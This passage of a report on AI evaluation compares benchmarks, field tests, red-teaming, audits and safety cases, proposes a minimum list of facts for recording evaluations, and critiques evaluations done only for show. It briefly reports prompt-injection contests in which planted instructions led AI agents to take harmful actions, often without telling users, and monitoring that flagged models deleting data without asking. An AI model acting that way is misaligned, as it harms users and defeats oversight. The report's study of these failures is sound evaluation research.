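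On the resulting benchmark, the assistant gives the wrong advice in 24 of the 400 emergencies, or 6%. After retraining, it does so in 8, or 2%, but the share of harmless cases it sends to hospital rises from 10% to 14%. Without the benchmark, the developers would not know how much safer retraining had made the assistant in emergencies, or how many more harmless cases it now sent to hospital.

Scoring emergencies separately is important because an overall accuracy figure can hide errors on them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions, to test the consumer health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 52% of the emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

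The health service then runs a field test with 12,000 callers to its nurse line. A random half use the assistant while on hold, and a nurse assesses everyone afterwards, so nobody depends on the assistant's advice. Each half includes 300 emergencies. The assistant tells 45 of its 300 to wait, and another 30 get the right advice but say they would have waited anyway. Together, that is 25% who would have waited, although the assistant gave the wrong advice in only 2% of emergencies on the benchmark. Many callers had stopped typing before they mentioned the symptom that mattered. Among emergency callers without the assistant, 28% would have waited, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without the field test, the health service would have released the assistant without knowing that it might not help.

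A real study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), found an even larger gap between models working alone and people using them. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK assessed medical scenarios at home. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group.

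Information was lost in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information needed. People also often left the right condition out of their final answer after the model had mentioned it. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer models may ask better questions. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, expects models to keep improving but calls performance in real-world triage "the litmus test".

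Before release, an outside auditor checks the health service's whole record to see whether every severe harm led to a test and every failure led to a decision. The auditor can match only nine of the eleven harms to a test. The auditor also finds that the developers shortened the assistant's replies between the benchmark and the field test, so both results were accurate, but for different versions of the assistant. Brundage and colleagues call such a change "configuration drift". The people who ran each test could easily have missed it because they saw only their own part of the work.

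Three months after release, a hospital reports eight patients who arrived dangerously late after using the assistant. For six of them, a son or daughter had typed the questions and couldn't describe the symptoms properly. Usage logs show that one conversation in nine is about someone else, but the health service had written its impact assessment on the assumption that people would ask about themselves. Without monitoring, it might never have questioned that assumption. It now has to revise the assessment and recruit carers for a new round of red-teaming.

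Real projects rarely follow this order, and a news story about a death may come before any impact assessment, but the links between the types still matter. Schwartz and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which knowledge of the setting guides both red-teaming, which looks for failures, and field testing, which examines how far those failures extend into regular use. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming becomes "performative" unless the organisation tracks what the team found, fixes it and checks that the fix has caused no new problems.

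### Where red-teaming belongs

The health service's red team worked for the developers, but an auditor could have hired the same nurses to hold the same conversations. Researchers and officials disagree about whether red-teaming is a kind of testing, an alternative to auditing or a tool for auditors.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats AI red-teaming as a kind of testing. In *AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 post on the agency's website, Spring and Bawa place it within testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the established engineering process for checking that software works and is fit for its purpose. They argue that AI's supposed peculiarities are familiar from older software. In the 1980s, for example, a software flaw in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. The flaw depended on operations happening in the wrong order,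 so it was hard to reproduce, as a chatbot's rare failures are. If AI fits the existing process, organisations don't need to build a second one.

The comparison is convincing for failures that come and go unpredictably. It is weaker when evaluators must decide what counts as a failure, because a radiation overdose is plainly a failure, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Placing red-teaming within TEVV also gives a developer little guidance on how to red-team. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* puts specific methods in an appendix because they are diverse and, in some cases, immature.

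Feffer, Sinha and colleagues describe red-teaming as one of several approaches, alongside impact assessments and audits. They were responding to policymakers who seemed to regard red-teaming as an answer to every risk. Red-teaming cannot address some problems, such as a model's environmental impact or the effects of many organisations relying on the same model.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before release, with red-teaming as one of its steps. The staff assess the system's social impact while deciding what the audit will cover, red-team the system later, and use the results to update their list of risks. One of the paper's two worked examples is a model for detecting child abuse, where a missed case could leave a child in danger and a false alarm could separate a family.

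CISA's view and the internal audit are compatible because Spring and Bawa classify the technique by what the testers do, while *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* shows a process in which they can do it. Similarly, a blood test is a laboratory technique that can also be part of a medical examination for life insurance.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compare institutional practices, which differ in who commissions the work, what it must produce and who relies on the result. The nurses could type the same messages in a red-team exercise or an audit. They are red-teaming if they report 46 failures so that the developers can fix them. Their work is part of an audit if an auditor hires them to check a claim that the assistant recognises 95% of emergencies, then signs a conclusion for the regulator.

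Sources still disagree about what red-teaming covers. Spring and Bawa define AI red-teaming as third-party work, which would exclude Microsoft's in-house team. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to have a wider remit, starting before there is anything to test, so that early work is closer to an impact assessment than to TEVV.

### Mistaking one kind of evidence for another

People often use the result of one type of evaluation as if it came from another. The table lists common examples of this error.

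| Evidence | What people mistake it for | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An impact assessment that lists a safeguard | Proof that the safeguard works | A test of the safeguard |
| A completed red-team exercise | Certification | A standard that the system had to meet |
| The share of red-team attempts that succeed | The chance of failure in ordinary use | How often users behave as the testers did |
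| A benchmark score | An estimate of risk | How often the situation arises, what people do next, and what would happen without the system |
| A favourable audit | A guarantee of safety | Evidence about anything the auditor did not examine |
| Few incident reports | Few incidents | Harms that nobody noticed or connected to the system |

A benchmark score can be far from an estimate of risk, as in the case of the health assistant. At the benchmark's rate of 2%, 40 of the 2,000 people with emergencies each month would be wrongly told to wait. At the field test's rate of 25%, 500 would wait, but at the comparison group's rate of 28%, 560 would wait without the assistant. A regulator who saw only the benchmark figure would greatly underestimate how many users delay getting help, and one who saw only the field test figure might blame the assistant for delays it didn't cause. These figures also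 assume that the public behaves like callers to a nurse line, who have already decided to seek advice.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* comes close to another of these errors, because its auditors estimate how likely each failure is from how often it occurred in adversarial testing. In the example, the estimate would be 46 out of 900, or about 5%. But the testers were trying to cause the failure, and a more skilled team might have reached 20% with the same assistant. The paper uses these estimates only to rank risks as high, medium or low, but even that ranking can be wrong if the testers put more effort into some failures than others.

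Treating red-teaming as certification can do harm in two ways. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues warn that it can become "approval-stamping", in which a company cites the exercise as reassurance without revealing what the testers found or what it fixed. They also cite Wood and Duggan's earlier warning that people may share less about possible weaknesses if they see red-teaming as an audit. This is plausible, since engineers have less reason to point testers to a weak spot if the testers are there to pass judgement. NIST tried to prevent this misunderstanding of its own programme by stressing in the evaluation plan that ARIA does not certify anything, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

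Audits have a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues call the "expectations gap". For example, the public may believe that an audit rules out fraud when the auditor's task was much narrower.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why the evidence shows that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 and that other industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

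The health service's main claim might be that people with an emergency are no less likely to seek help in time if they use the assistant. To support it, the service would have to argue for several smaller claims:

- The list of harms covers the people who will use the assistant. The evidence comes from the impact assessment and monitoring.
- The developers have fixed the known patterns of failure. The evidence comes from red-teaming and the benchmark.
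- People act at least as safely with the assistant as without it. The evidence comes from the field test.
- All these results apply to the version in use. The evidence comes from the audit.

Setting out the claims in this way makes substitution errors easier to spot, because each piece of evidence has to support a stated claim. The reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim matters too. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI because it attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough.

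Their main objection is that AI developers tend to write safety cases at the end of development, to justify a release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its dangers throughout the design, not just because it didn't crash in testing. A safety case should likewise begin with development and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

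Feakins and colleagues cite a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This answers the objection only if developers let the evidence change the argument. A company could begin its safety case on the first day of development and still include only evidence that supports release.

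Even an honest safety case can be weak if its sources of evidence share a flaw. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous assistant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Now suppose half of each test's misses come from one mistaken assumption that affects all three. The chance that all three miss it is then about 10%, more than twelve times as high, even though each test's own miss rate is still 20%.

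Bean, Payne and colleagues found a shared flaw of this kind. They tested the models with real people, on medical exam questions, and with simulated patients played by another language model. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions relevant to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. The simulated patients also did better than real people, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. Neither the exam questions nor the simulated patients captured how real people leave things out and misunderstand advice, so citing both in a safety case would not provide the two separate supports it would seem to.

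Such a flaw can spread when one type of evaluation relies on evidence from another. The health service's impact assessment assumed that people would write about their own symptoms. The red team therefore played patients, the clinicians based the benchmark on those conversations, and the field test recruited people calling about themselves. The auditor confirmed that the tests matched the list of harms, but the list was incomplete.

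Some researchers recommend deliberately reusing material across evaluations. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) proposes turning real uses of AI into scenarios for red-teaming, user testing and assessments of an organisation's risks. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses the same tasks in all three of its kinds of testing. Shared scenarios make results easier to compare, but if the scenarios leave out a group, such as carers, every test based on them will leave out that group too.

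An organisation can reduce this risk by asking, for each pair of results in its safety case, what single mistake would make both wrong. It also needs some evidence from people who didn't work from its list of harms. The hospital staff who noticed the late arrivals had never seen the impact assessment, so they didn't share the assumption in it about who would be typing.

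## What a taxonomy of evaluations has to record

The health service's auditor discovered that the benchmark and the field test had used different versions of the assistant. Nobody could have inferred this from the names "benchmark" and "field test", but it changed what could be concluded from the two results together. A taxonomy, or system for sorting evaluations, is useful if it gets people to record such facts. Researchers have published several taxonomies, and disagree mainly about which facts matter.

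### What the published schemes sort

Bogen first classifies each exercise by its purpose. People may want to *inform* themselves about a system's features and risks, *evaluate* whether it or its safeguards are adequate, *communicate* what they know to others, or *change* what someone does. Bogen then places the exercise on two axes, scope and independence. Scope runs from exploratory (looking for any harm), through structured (working through a known list) and focused (studying one harm), to specific (comparing one measure with a defined requirement). Independence is higher when the company under study has less control over the questions and the findings. The axes can vary separately because a developer can measure one narrow number on its own product, and a campaign group can explore widely without permission. But two exercises could match on purpose, scope and independence even if one tested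 a bare model and the other a finished product.

*Towards AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluations by what is being evaluated. Its main distinction is between components, such as training data and models, and whole systems. It then separates narrow AI, built for set tasks, from general AI, whose evaluators must also look for abilities that nobody planned. The paper's diagram of these categories makes it hard to mistake a result about a model for one about a system. The paper also maps which organisations should evaluate at which stage of development, but it does not record how independent an evaluator is.

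Other schemes describe the design of a test. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven choices that remain once an evaluator has chosen an object and a property to measure: the setting, the type of task, the source of inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, the type of metric and the scoring method. The paper applies this list to three studies of whether AI could help with biological attacks. RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI each compared people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet, so they could estimate what AI adds. Google DeepMind's evaluators wrote adversarial prompts and counted problematic replies, which does not give that estimate.

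*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) goes into more detail, dividing a test into seven elements, from the target and the task to the analysis of results, and including smaller items such as the model's exact version and settings. Carro and colleagues correctly object that Dow and colleagues cover only generative AI. They also object that the scheme covers only safety, although Dow and colleagues intend their dimensions for any capability or risk. Carro and colleagues' own framework excludes studies of AI's effects after deployment. Neither scheme has an entry for who paid for the work or what depends on the result.

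Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, sort research traditions. They labelled more than 125 papers on eleven dimensions and identified six "paradigms", groups of studies with similar goals, methods and assumptions:

- *Benchmarking* (72 papers) compares systems on standard tasks.
- *Exploratory* work (18) tests a hypothesis about why a system behaves as it does.
- *Construct-oriented* work (15) infers underlying abilities, as psychologists do with people.
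- *Evals* (13) look for unsafe behaviour, often by red-teaming.
- *TEVV* (10) seeks guarantees of reliable operation, for example in self-driving cars.
- *Real-world impact* work (4) measures what happens when people use a system.

Because Burden and colleagues survey tests of AI's behaviour and impact, audits of a company's governance have no place in their scheme.

The schemes put red-teaming in quite different places.

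| Scheme | Where red-teaming goes | What has no category |
|---|---|---|
| Bogen | At either end of the scope axis, depending on its aim | Whether the object is a model or a system |
| Xia and colleagues | Under testing, for both models and systems | The evaluator's independence |
| Dow and colleagues | Nowhere in particular; its features are spread over several dimensions | The evaluator, and the decision at stake |
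| Carro and colleagues | Under inputs, as a way of producing them | Effects after deployment |
| Burden and colleagues | Under evals, as a common method | Audits of organisations |

### Why a tree of types fails

The simplest taxonomy is a tree that puts each evaluation on exactly one branch. Official lists often look like this. The Frontier Model Forum lists benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies separately, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that red-teaming doesn't randomise participants or estimate effects on human performance.

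RAND's study of biological attacks doesn't fit a single category. Its subtitle is "A Red-Team Approach", but it had a comparison group without AI, which is the defining feature of an uplift study. If it were filed under only one of these types, people looking for the other would miss it.

One exercise can also have several aims. According to Bogen, OpenAI told the red-teamers for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to explore new risks and to stress-test the model's defences against known ones. NIST defines red-teaming and model testing as two "testing levels" within the ARIA pilot, so the pilot as a whole belongs in neither category.

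Evidence can also move between types. Gray Swan's contest, for example, supplied the attacks for a benchmark. Suppose an auditor reruns those attacks to check a developer's claim that its email agent resists such attacks. The same attacks have now been part of a red-teaming exercise, a benchmark and an audit. If a regulator files them under only one of these headings, anyone searching the other two will miss them, but if they appear under all three, a reader may count one body of evidence three times.

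Drawing the boundary between types of evaluation in the wrong place can leave evaluators without useful guidance. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming from its scope, including automated kinds such as refusal testing. But an automated refusal test is usually, in effect, a benchmark, so its designers need the same guidance on sample size and faulty judges. By contrast, the document says that many of its practices also apply to tests of AI agents.

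Burden and colleagues provide the best evidence for a tree. They sorted about 126 papers into six groups whose totals add up to 132, so they needed only about six extra placements. One paper that fell into more than one group used language models to write a large set of questions about harmful behaviour, so it had the form of a benchmark but served the purpose of an eval. If overlaps are this rare, a tree with a few cross-references might be enough. But the sample consists of research papers, which tend to follow the conventions of one field. It leaves out company audits and most impact assessments, which are the most likely to borrow evidence from elsewhere.

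Trees do work for things that are nested. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces each benchmark score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a published collection, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, is its accuracy on the advanced questions of a version called MATH-500, as published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A tree suits scores because each has only one such origin, whereas an evaluation can have several purposes and methods.

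### Dimensions, and the objection that they are unwieldy

The alternative is to describe each evaluation by its value on several dimensions, without first assigning it to a single category. The familiar names remain useful as shorthand for common combinations of values. *A Taxonomy Of AI System Evaluations* (Riché, JaimeRV and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach to red-teaming, which it classifies as one possible "elicitation mode", a search for a system's worst behaviour. The other modes include a search for the system's best performance and a neutral test.

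A taxonomy's dimensions work best if they can vary independently. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Meta, has five dimensions: context, scope, structure, method and alignment (how reliable and valid the test is). It calls them "orthogonal", meaning independent, but they overlap a little, since contamination appears both as something to measure and as a threat to validity. People can also fill in the categories wrongly. The sample factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists 80 questions but describes the design as a continuous arena with periodic updates.

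A more serious limit is that a factsheet describes a test, not a particular use of it. HumanEval, the set of programming problems, has one factsheet, which lists contamination as a possible problem because the problems are public. But Baidu's ERNIE had memorised nearly all of HumanEval, while DeepSeek's model had memorised much less, so equal scores from the two would mean different things. A reader needs a record of each run to know this.

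The strongest objection to dimensions comes from law and procurement. A statute has to say who must do what, and an official has to be able to tell whether they did it. "Carry out an audit" is short, whereas Riché and colleagues list 24 dimensions. If each had only three possible values, there would be about 282 billion combinations. (Riché and colleagues were themselves not especially satisfied with the result, and released it as unfinished work.)

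People may not fill in long documentation forms. When Reuel, Chim and colleagues compared public documentation for 635 benchmarks with their own reporting scheme, the median benchmark covered 10.7% of the information in the scheme. Nobody had asked the benchmarks' developers to use it, so the figure doesn't show that they would refuse, but the researchers also report that earlier documentation forms were little used. They therefore fill in what they can automatically, accept incomplete records, and offer separate views for researchers and policymakers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adds that heavier reporting duties could most burden small developers and organisations in poorer countries.

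However, laws that use a short name often have to define it by dimensions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to get an audit, and it sets rules on the auditor's independence, access to data, timing and conclusions. Bogen notes that any report that isn't fully positive must also recommend improvements and give a timeframe for them. Without these details, platforms could meet the audit requirement by doing very little.

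Contracts can do the same. Suppose a city is buying a chatbot to advise tenants who face eviction. If the city asks for "an independent audit" in its tender, a supplier could submit a year-old review of the underlying model by a firm it chose itself. The city could instead require a test of the finished chatbot, within three months of launch, by a law clinic that the city picks, with at most 5% of answers wrong. An official can check those four facts without deciding what counts as an audit. The city could also require the supplier to repeat the test. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that AI governance needs ongoing evaluation grounded in law. None of the usual names for types of evaluation indicates how often to do it.

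The objection still has some force, because a city with no experience of AI might specify the wrong four facts. It would need a short list to choose from.

### A minimum list

The ten items below are this report's own synthesis, not a published standard. An item belongs on the list if two evaluations that differ only in that item would justify different conclusions or actions. The example pairs are all evaluations of the city's chatbot in which housing lawyers grade its answers to 300 questions.

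| Item | Two evaluations that differ only on this item | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be supported | The city wants to know whether the chatbot can give wrong advice, or whether it rarely does | One wrong answer shows that it can, but not how often it does |
| Object | The lawyers test the bare model, or the finished chatbot with the city's housing rules attached | The rules may correct the model or confuse it |
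| Harm or property | They grade the answers for legal errors, or for revealing other tenants' details | An accurate chatbot can still leak private information |
| Source of evidence | They write the questions themselves, or take them from real calls | Tenants leave out facts that a lawyer would include |
| Evaluator and independence | The supplier picks and pays the lawyers, or the city does | Lawyers who want more work from the supplier may mark doubtful answers generously |
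| Access | They see only the answers, or also the chatbot's standing instructions | The instructions might contain the answers to the test |
| Timing | They test a month before the eviction law changes, or a month after | Good advice may have become bad advice |
| Standard of judgement | The city sets the 5% limit beforehand, or after learning that 14 answers (4.7%) were wrong | A limit chosen afterwards can be made to fit the result |
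| Decision attached | The city will reject the chatbot if it fails, or has already signed the contract | Failure can stop the purchase only if the city is still free to refuse |
| Disclosure | The city publishes the graded answers, or only the word "passed" | Tenants' groups can't check grading that they can't read |

Some items, such as whether an evaluator is "external", need more than a one-word entry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier studies in which many "external" assessments were hybrids. The developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. A useful record would cover those four facts separately, since an evaluator can be independent of the developer in one respect but not in another.

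The object of an evaluation may take a paragraph to describe, including the model's version, tools and filters. According to UK AISI, the members of the international network agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but how to do so remains an open question. Until a method is settled, two teams that both say they tested "the system" may have tested different things.

Elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a behaviour, could reasonably be an eleventh item. Riché and colleagues describe it by the technique, the mode and the amount of pressure. Two red teams could use the same methods on the same chatbot, one for a day and the other for a month, and failing to bring out the behaviour after a month would be more reassuring. The list above treats this effort as part of the source of evidence, which works only if the record includes it. A separate entry would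 be safer for dangerous abilities, where a half-hearted attempt can produce a falsely low score.

The decision belongs on the list because it affects what people should do with the result, and because a supplier with a sale at stake has more reason to influence the test. Including it is also debatable, since the chatbot's answers are equally good or bad whether or not the city has signed. Riché and colleagues suggest that an exercise with no standard for a good result is a "characterisation" rather than an evaluation. That would exclude a good deal of useful exploration, so it seems better to count such work as evaluation and record that it had no standard.

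### Four evaluations described with the list

The next table applies the list to four exercises from earlier sections.

| | *Humanity's First Exam* | Gray Swan's contest | OpenAI's replay of coding tasks | METR's misalignment review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Good average scores hide unreliable performance | Planted instructions can make AI agents cause harm | GPT-6 Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol | The risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026 |
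| Object | 18 models | 13 models working as agents | Astra, with another AI simulating its tools | Anthropic's written argument |
| Harm or property | Consistency on easy questions | A harmful action set for each scenario | Serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking | Catastrophe through misalignment |
| Source of evidence | Six tries at each of 544 questions | 271,588 attempts by 464 people | 54,218 conversations that Astra continued | The internal version of the company's risk report |
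| Evaluator and independence | Google researchers, testing models from Google and its competitors | A security company, with contestants from the public | OpenAI, testing its own models | METR, with Anthropic able to veto publication |
| Access | The models' answers | The conversation before the attack, but not the model's name | Staff conversations and the model's written reasoning | The report, but not the monitoring records behind it |
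| Timing | Published in November 2026 | One contest, published in 2026 | Around the model's release | October 2026, on the risk in July |
| Standard of judgement | An answer key | Whether the agent took the set action, usually without telling the user | An automated monitor's levels of severity | The reviewers' own judgement |
| Decision attached | None known | Who wins the prizes | A guide to risks inside OpenAI | None known |
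| Disclosure | Scores by model | Success rates by model | Numbers of flags | The whole review, unredacted |

OpenAI's replay has no common name. Like monitoring, it uses real conversations, but no real user sees the new replies. Like a benchmark, it repeats a fixed set of tasks, but it has no answer key. A tree would need a new branch for it, but the list can already describe it.

A taxonomy is more accurate if it records the evaluator's independence for each result, because one entry for a whole paper cannot show when independence varies within it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's researchers are a first party when they report on Gemini 4 and a third party when they report on GPT-6.2 Astra. The paper ranks Astra above both Gemini models in its top five, so it shows no obvious sign of favouritism.

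Filling in the table takes judgement too. METR's reviewers examined an argument about Anthropic's models. Someone could reasonably enter the models as the object, because METR's conclusion is about the risk from them, but a reader might then think that METR had tested them for this review.

### What coverage studies find

A scheme with several dimensions also lets researchers look for combinations that nobody has evaluated. The best-known early attempt, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), labelled more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. It classified them by type of risk, modality (such as text, images or audio) and which of the three layers they covered (capability, human interaction or systemic impact).

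They found gaps on all three dimensions. The vast majority of evaluations covered only text, while four covered audio and none covered video. Few dealt with malicious use, threats to people's autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Most assessed a model's output in isolation from any user.

Even risks with many evaluations could be covered narrowly. Of 95 evaluations of toxic content and the misrepresentation of social groups, 23% measured bias through associations between gender and occupation. Only six of those relied on gender and occupation alone, but few tests in the collection considered traits such as disability, age or religion.

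The size of a gap depends partly on the rules for inclusion. Rauh and colleagues searched only English-language publications and counted a test only if someone had already applied it to generative AI. The second rule excluded existing tests for harmful video, so the count of zero meant that nobody had published results of using them on a video generator. The count is also three years old and is weak evidence about video generators in 2026.

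Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues also asked who did the evaluating. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them entirely by third parties. They scored each one from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

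Part of this difference probably comes from the method. A developer's report scores zero for every subject it omits, whereas the researchers found third-party studies by searching for those subjects, so nearly every study had something to score. The findings about individual subjects are more informative. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (about 8%) mentioned data and moderation labour. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap because they don't know whom the developer employed or on what terms.

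The average score for reporting on environmental impact also fell, from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. One developer told the researchers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". The researchers report a similar decline for bias, but that trend is less clear because the average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter they studied. Quarterly averages based on so few models can change a lot by chance.

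A taxonomy that classifies evaluations only by risk might show that environmental impact tests exist without showing that the companies with the best data have largely stopped publishing it.

In the largest recent count, Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected more than 100,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold 51.9% of the time. Those cases may not be typical, and different test settings could explain many of the disagreements. But readers usually can't check, because 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

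*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for missing context in 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it explained several aspects of the work, not on how well the evaluators had done it. The reports gave a fair amount of detail about what the evaluators had tested (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15), but far less about what access they had (0.35) and how the developer or sponsor had chosen and paid them (0.15). Twenty hand-picked reports can't represent the whole field, and some evaluators have since become more open, as Transluce was about its terms with OpenAI. But a taxonomy that sorts evaluations only by object and method would not record the evaluators' access or how they were chosen and paid, which these reports most often left out.

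## When an evaluation is only for show

A report that omits the evaluators' access and pay may still describe careful work. Critics worry more about evaluations that could never have produced bad news, or whose bad news nobody would have acted on. Such evaluations are for show, in that they mainly create an appearance of diligence and their results could inform or change little. Writers on security, accounting and AI have criticized them under at least four names, which refer to somewhat different faults.

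### Four versions of the charge

The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term *security theatre* for visible precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues applied it to AI in 2024. They consider existing red-team tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient", and use the term only for cases where people present red-teaming as an answer to every risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times, but the order's definition of the term did not specify which risks testers should look for, who should take part or how they should report their findings. When NIST asked for comments on red-teaming, even companies with experience of it wanted concrete guidance.

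In a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used the term *audit-washing* and warned that an inadequate audit can give cover to a company whose system does harm. An audit that examines too little may have this effect even if the auditor is honest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the audits under New York City's law on hiring software, which appear too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

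*Safetywashing* means presenting a gain in a model's general ability as a gain in safety. The test may be accurate and the score real, but the developer misstates what the score shows.

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the broadest version of the charge in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes audits as rituals of verification. In the 1980s and 1990s, British auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often couldn't judge the surgery or the teaching, so they checked whether each organisation had a system for checking itself, and organisations built systems that auditors could check. Everyone can be sincere, and the paperwork can be in order, without anyone learning whether patients got better. The AI equivalent would be an auditor who confirms that a developer has a red-teaming policy and a signed red-team report, but never asks what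 the red team tried.

### The argument behind the charge

All four versions rely on roughly the same argument:

1. Someone cites an evaluation as a reason to feel reassured about an AI system.
2. Either an unsafe system would probably have passed too, or a bad result would have changed nothing.
3. An evaluation that fits either description gives no reason for reassurance.
4. So the person citing it has given no reason for reassurance.

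The first premise excludes many weak evaluations. An engineer who runs a rough test to look for bugs isn't using it to reassure anyone. The premise also means that the same evaluation can be useful to the engineers who ran it and still be for show in a press release.

The two halves of the second premise need different evidence. An unsafe system would probably have passed if the likelihood ratio of a clean result is close to 1. All six early red-team exercises found harmful behaviour, so they don't fit that description. The complaint about them must be that their findings changed too little, since none of the six stopped a release. Six cases are few, but Feffer, Sinha and colleagues also give a reason to expect this outcome. A company's own red team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it but often can't enforce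 it.

The third premise is too strong. A restaurant inspector who can't close a dirty kitchen can still tell diners which kitchens are clean. Suppose developers build 100 models, 30 of them unsafe, and a good test flags 27 of the unsafe models and 7 of the 70 acceptable ones. The table shows the share of unsafe models among those a customer might choose.

| | Developers withhold the flagged models | Developers release everything |
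|---|---|---|
| The public sees each result | 3 of 66 (5%) | 3 of 66 (5%) that passed, 27 of 34 (79%) that were flagged |
| The public hears only that developers tested every model | 3 of 66 (5%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The bottom right cell is the only one where the customer is no better off than if nobody had run the test. The premise is therefore true if a bad result would have changed nothing *and* stayed secret. Publishing a bad result lets a hospital avoid the model, but it doesn't protect people who never had that choice, such as those caught in an epidemic that a criminal started with the model's help.

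### What can be said for weak evaluations

One defence of a superficial first audit is that it can lead to better ones. The developer learns which logs to keep, the auditor learns which to ask for, and the next developer finds it harder to refuse an audit. Similarly, Britain made company audits compulsory decades before the profession had its first formal accounting standard.

This is a good reason to run a weak evaluation, but not to cite it as proof of safety. NIST called its ARIA exercise a pilot and stressed that it certified nothing, but still learned from it. Weak evaluation practices also don't always improve. Power observed that people tend to respond to failed audits by asking for more auditing. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to auditing AI can even be "actively harmful". They think internal auditing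 "easily becomes safety-washing", and that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

Another defence is that confidentiality can hide real work. A company that publishes one vague sentence about its biological weapons tests may have run excellent tests and kept the details from people who would misuse them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues concede that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a vague report that the evaluation was for show, but they have no reason to be reassured by it either. Companies could often say more without helping an attacker. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues suggest disclosing what the exercise cost and which important risks the team knowingly left untested.

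Saying that an evaluation is only for show doesn't have to mean accusing honest people of deceit, though defenders may also object that it does. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, write that people can present ability as safety "intentionally or not", and describe three ways it happens: companies want good publicity, researchers want grants from funders who care about safety, and people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes must be about safety. Only the desire for publicity comes close to deceit, and even then the people making the claim may believe it. Motives matter more when someone tries to fix the problem, because a company that mainly wants to appear careful will look for the easiest way to meet any new requirement.

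### Safety scores that track ability

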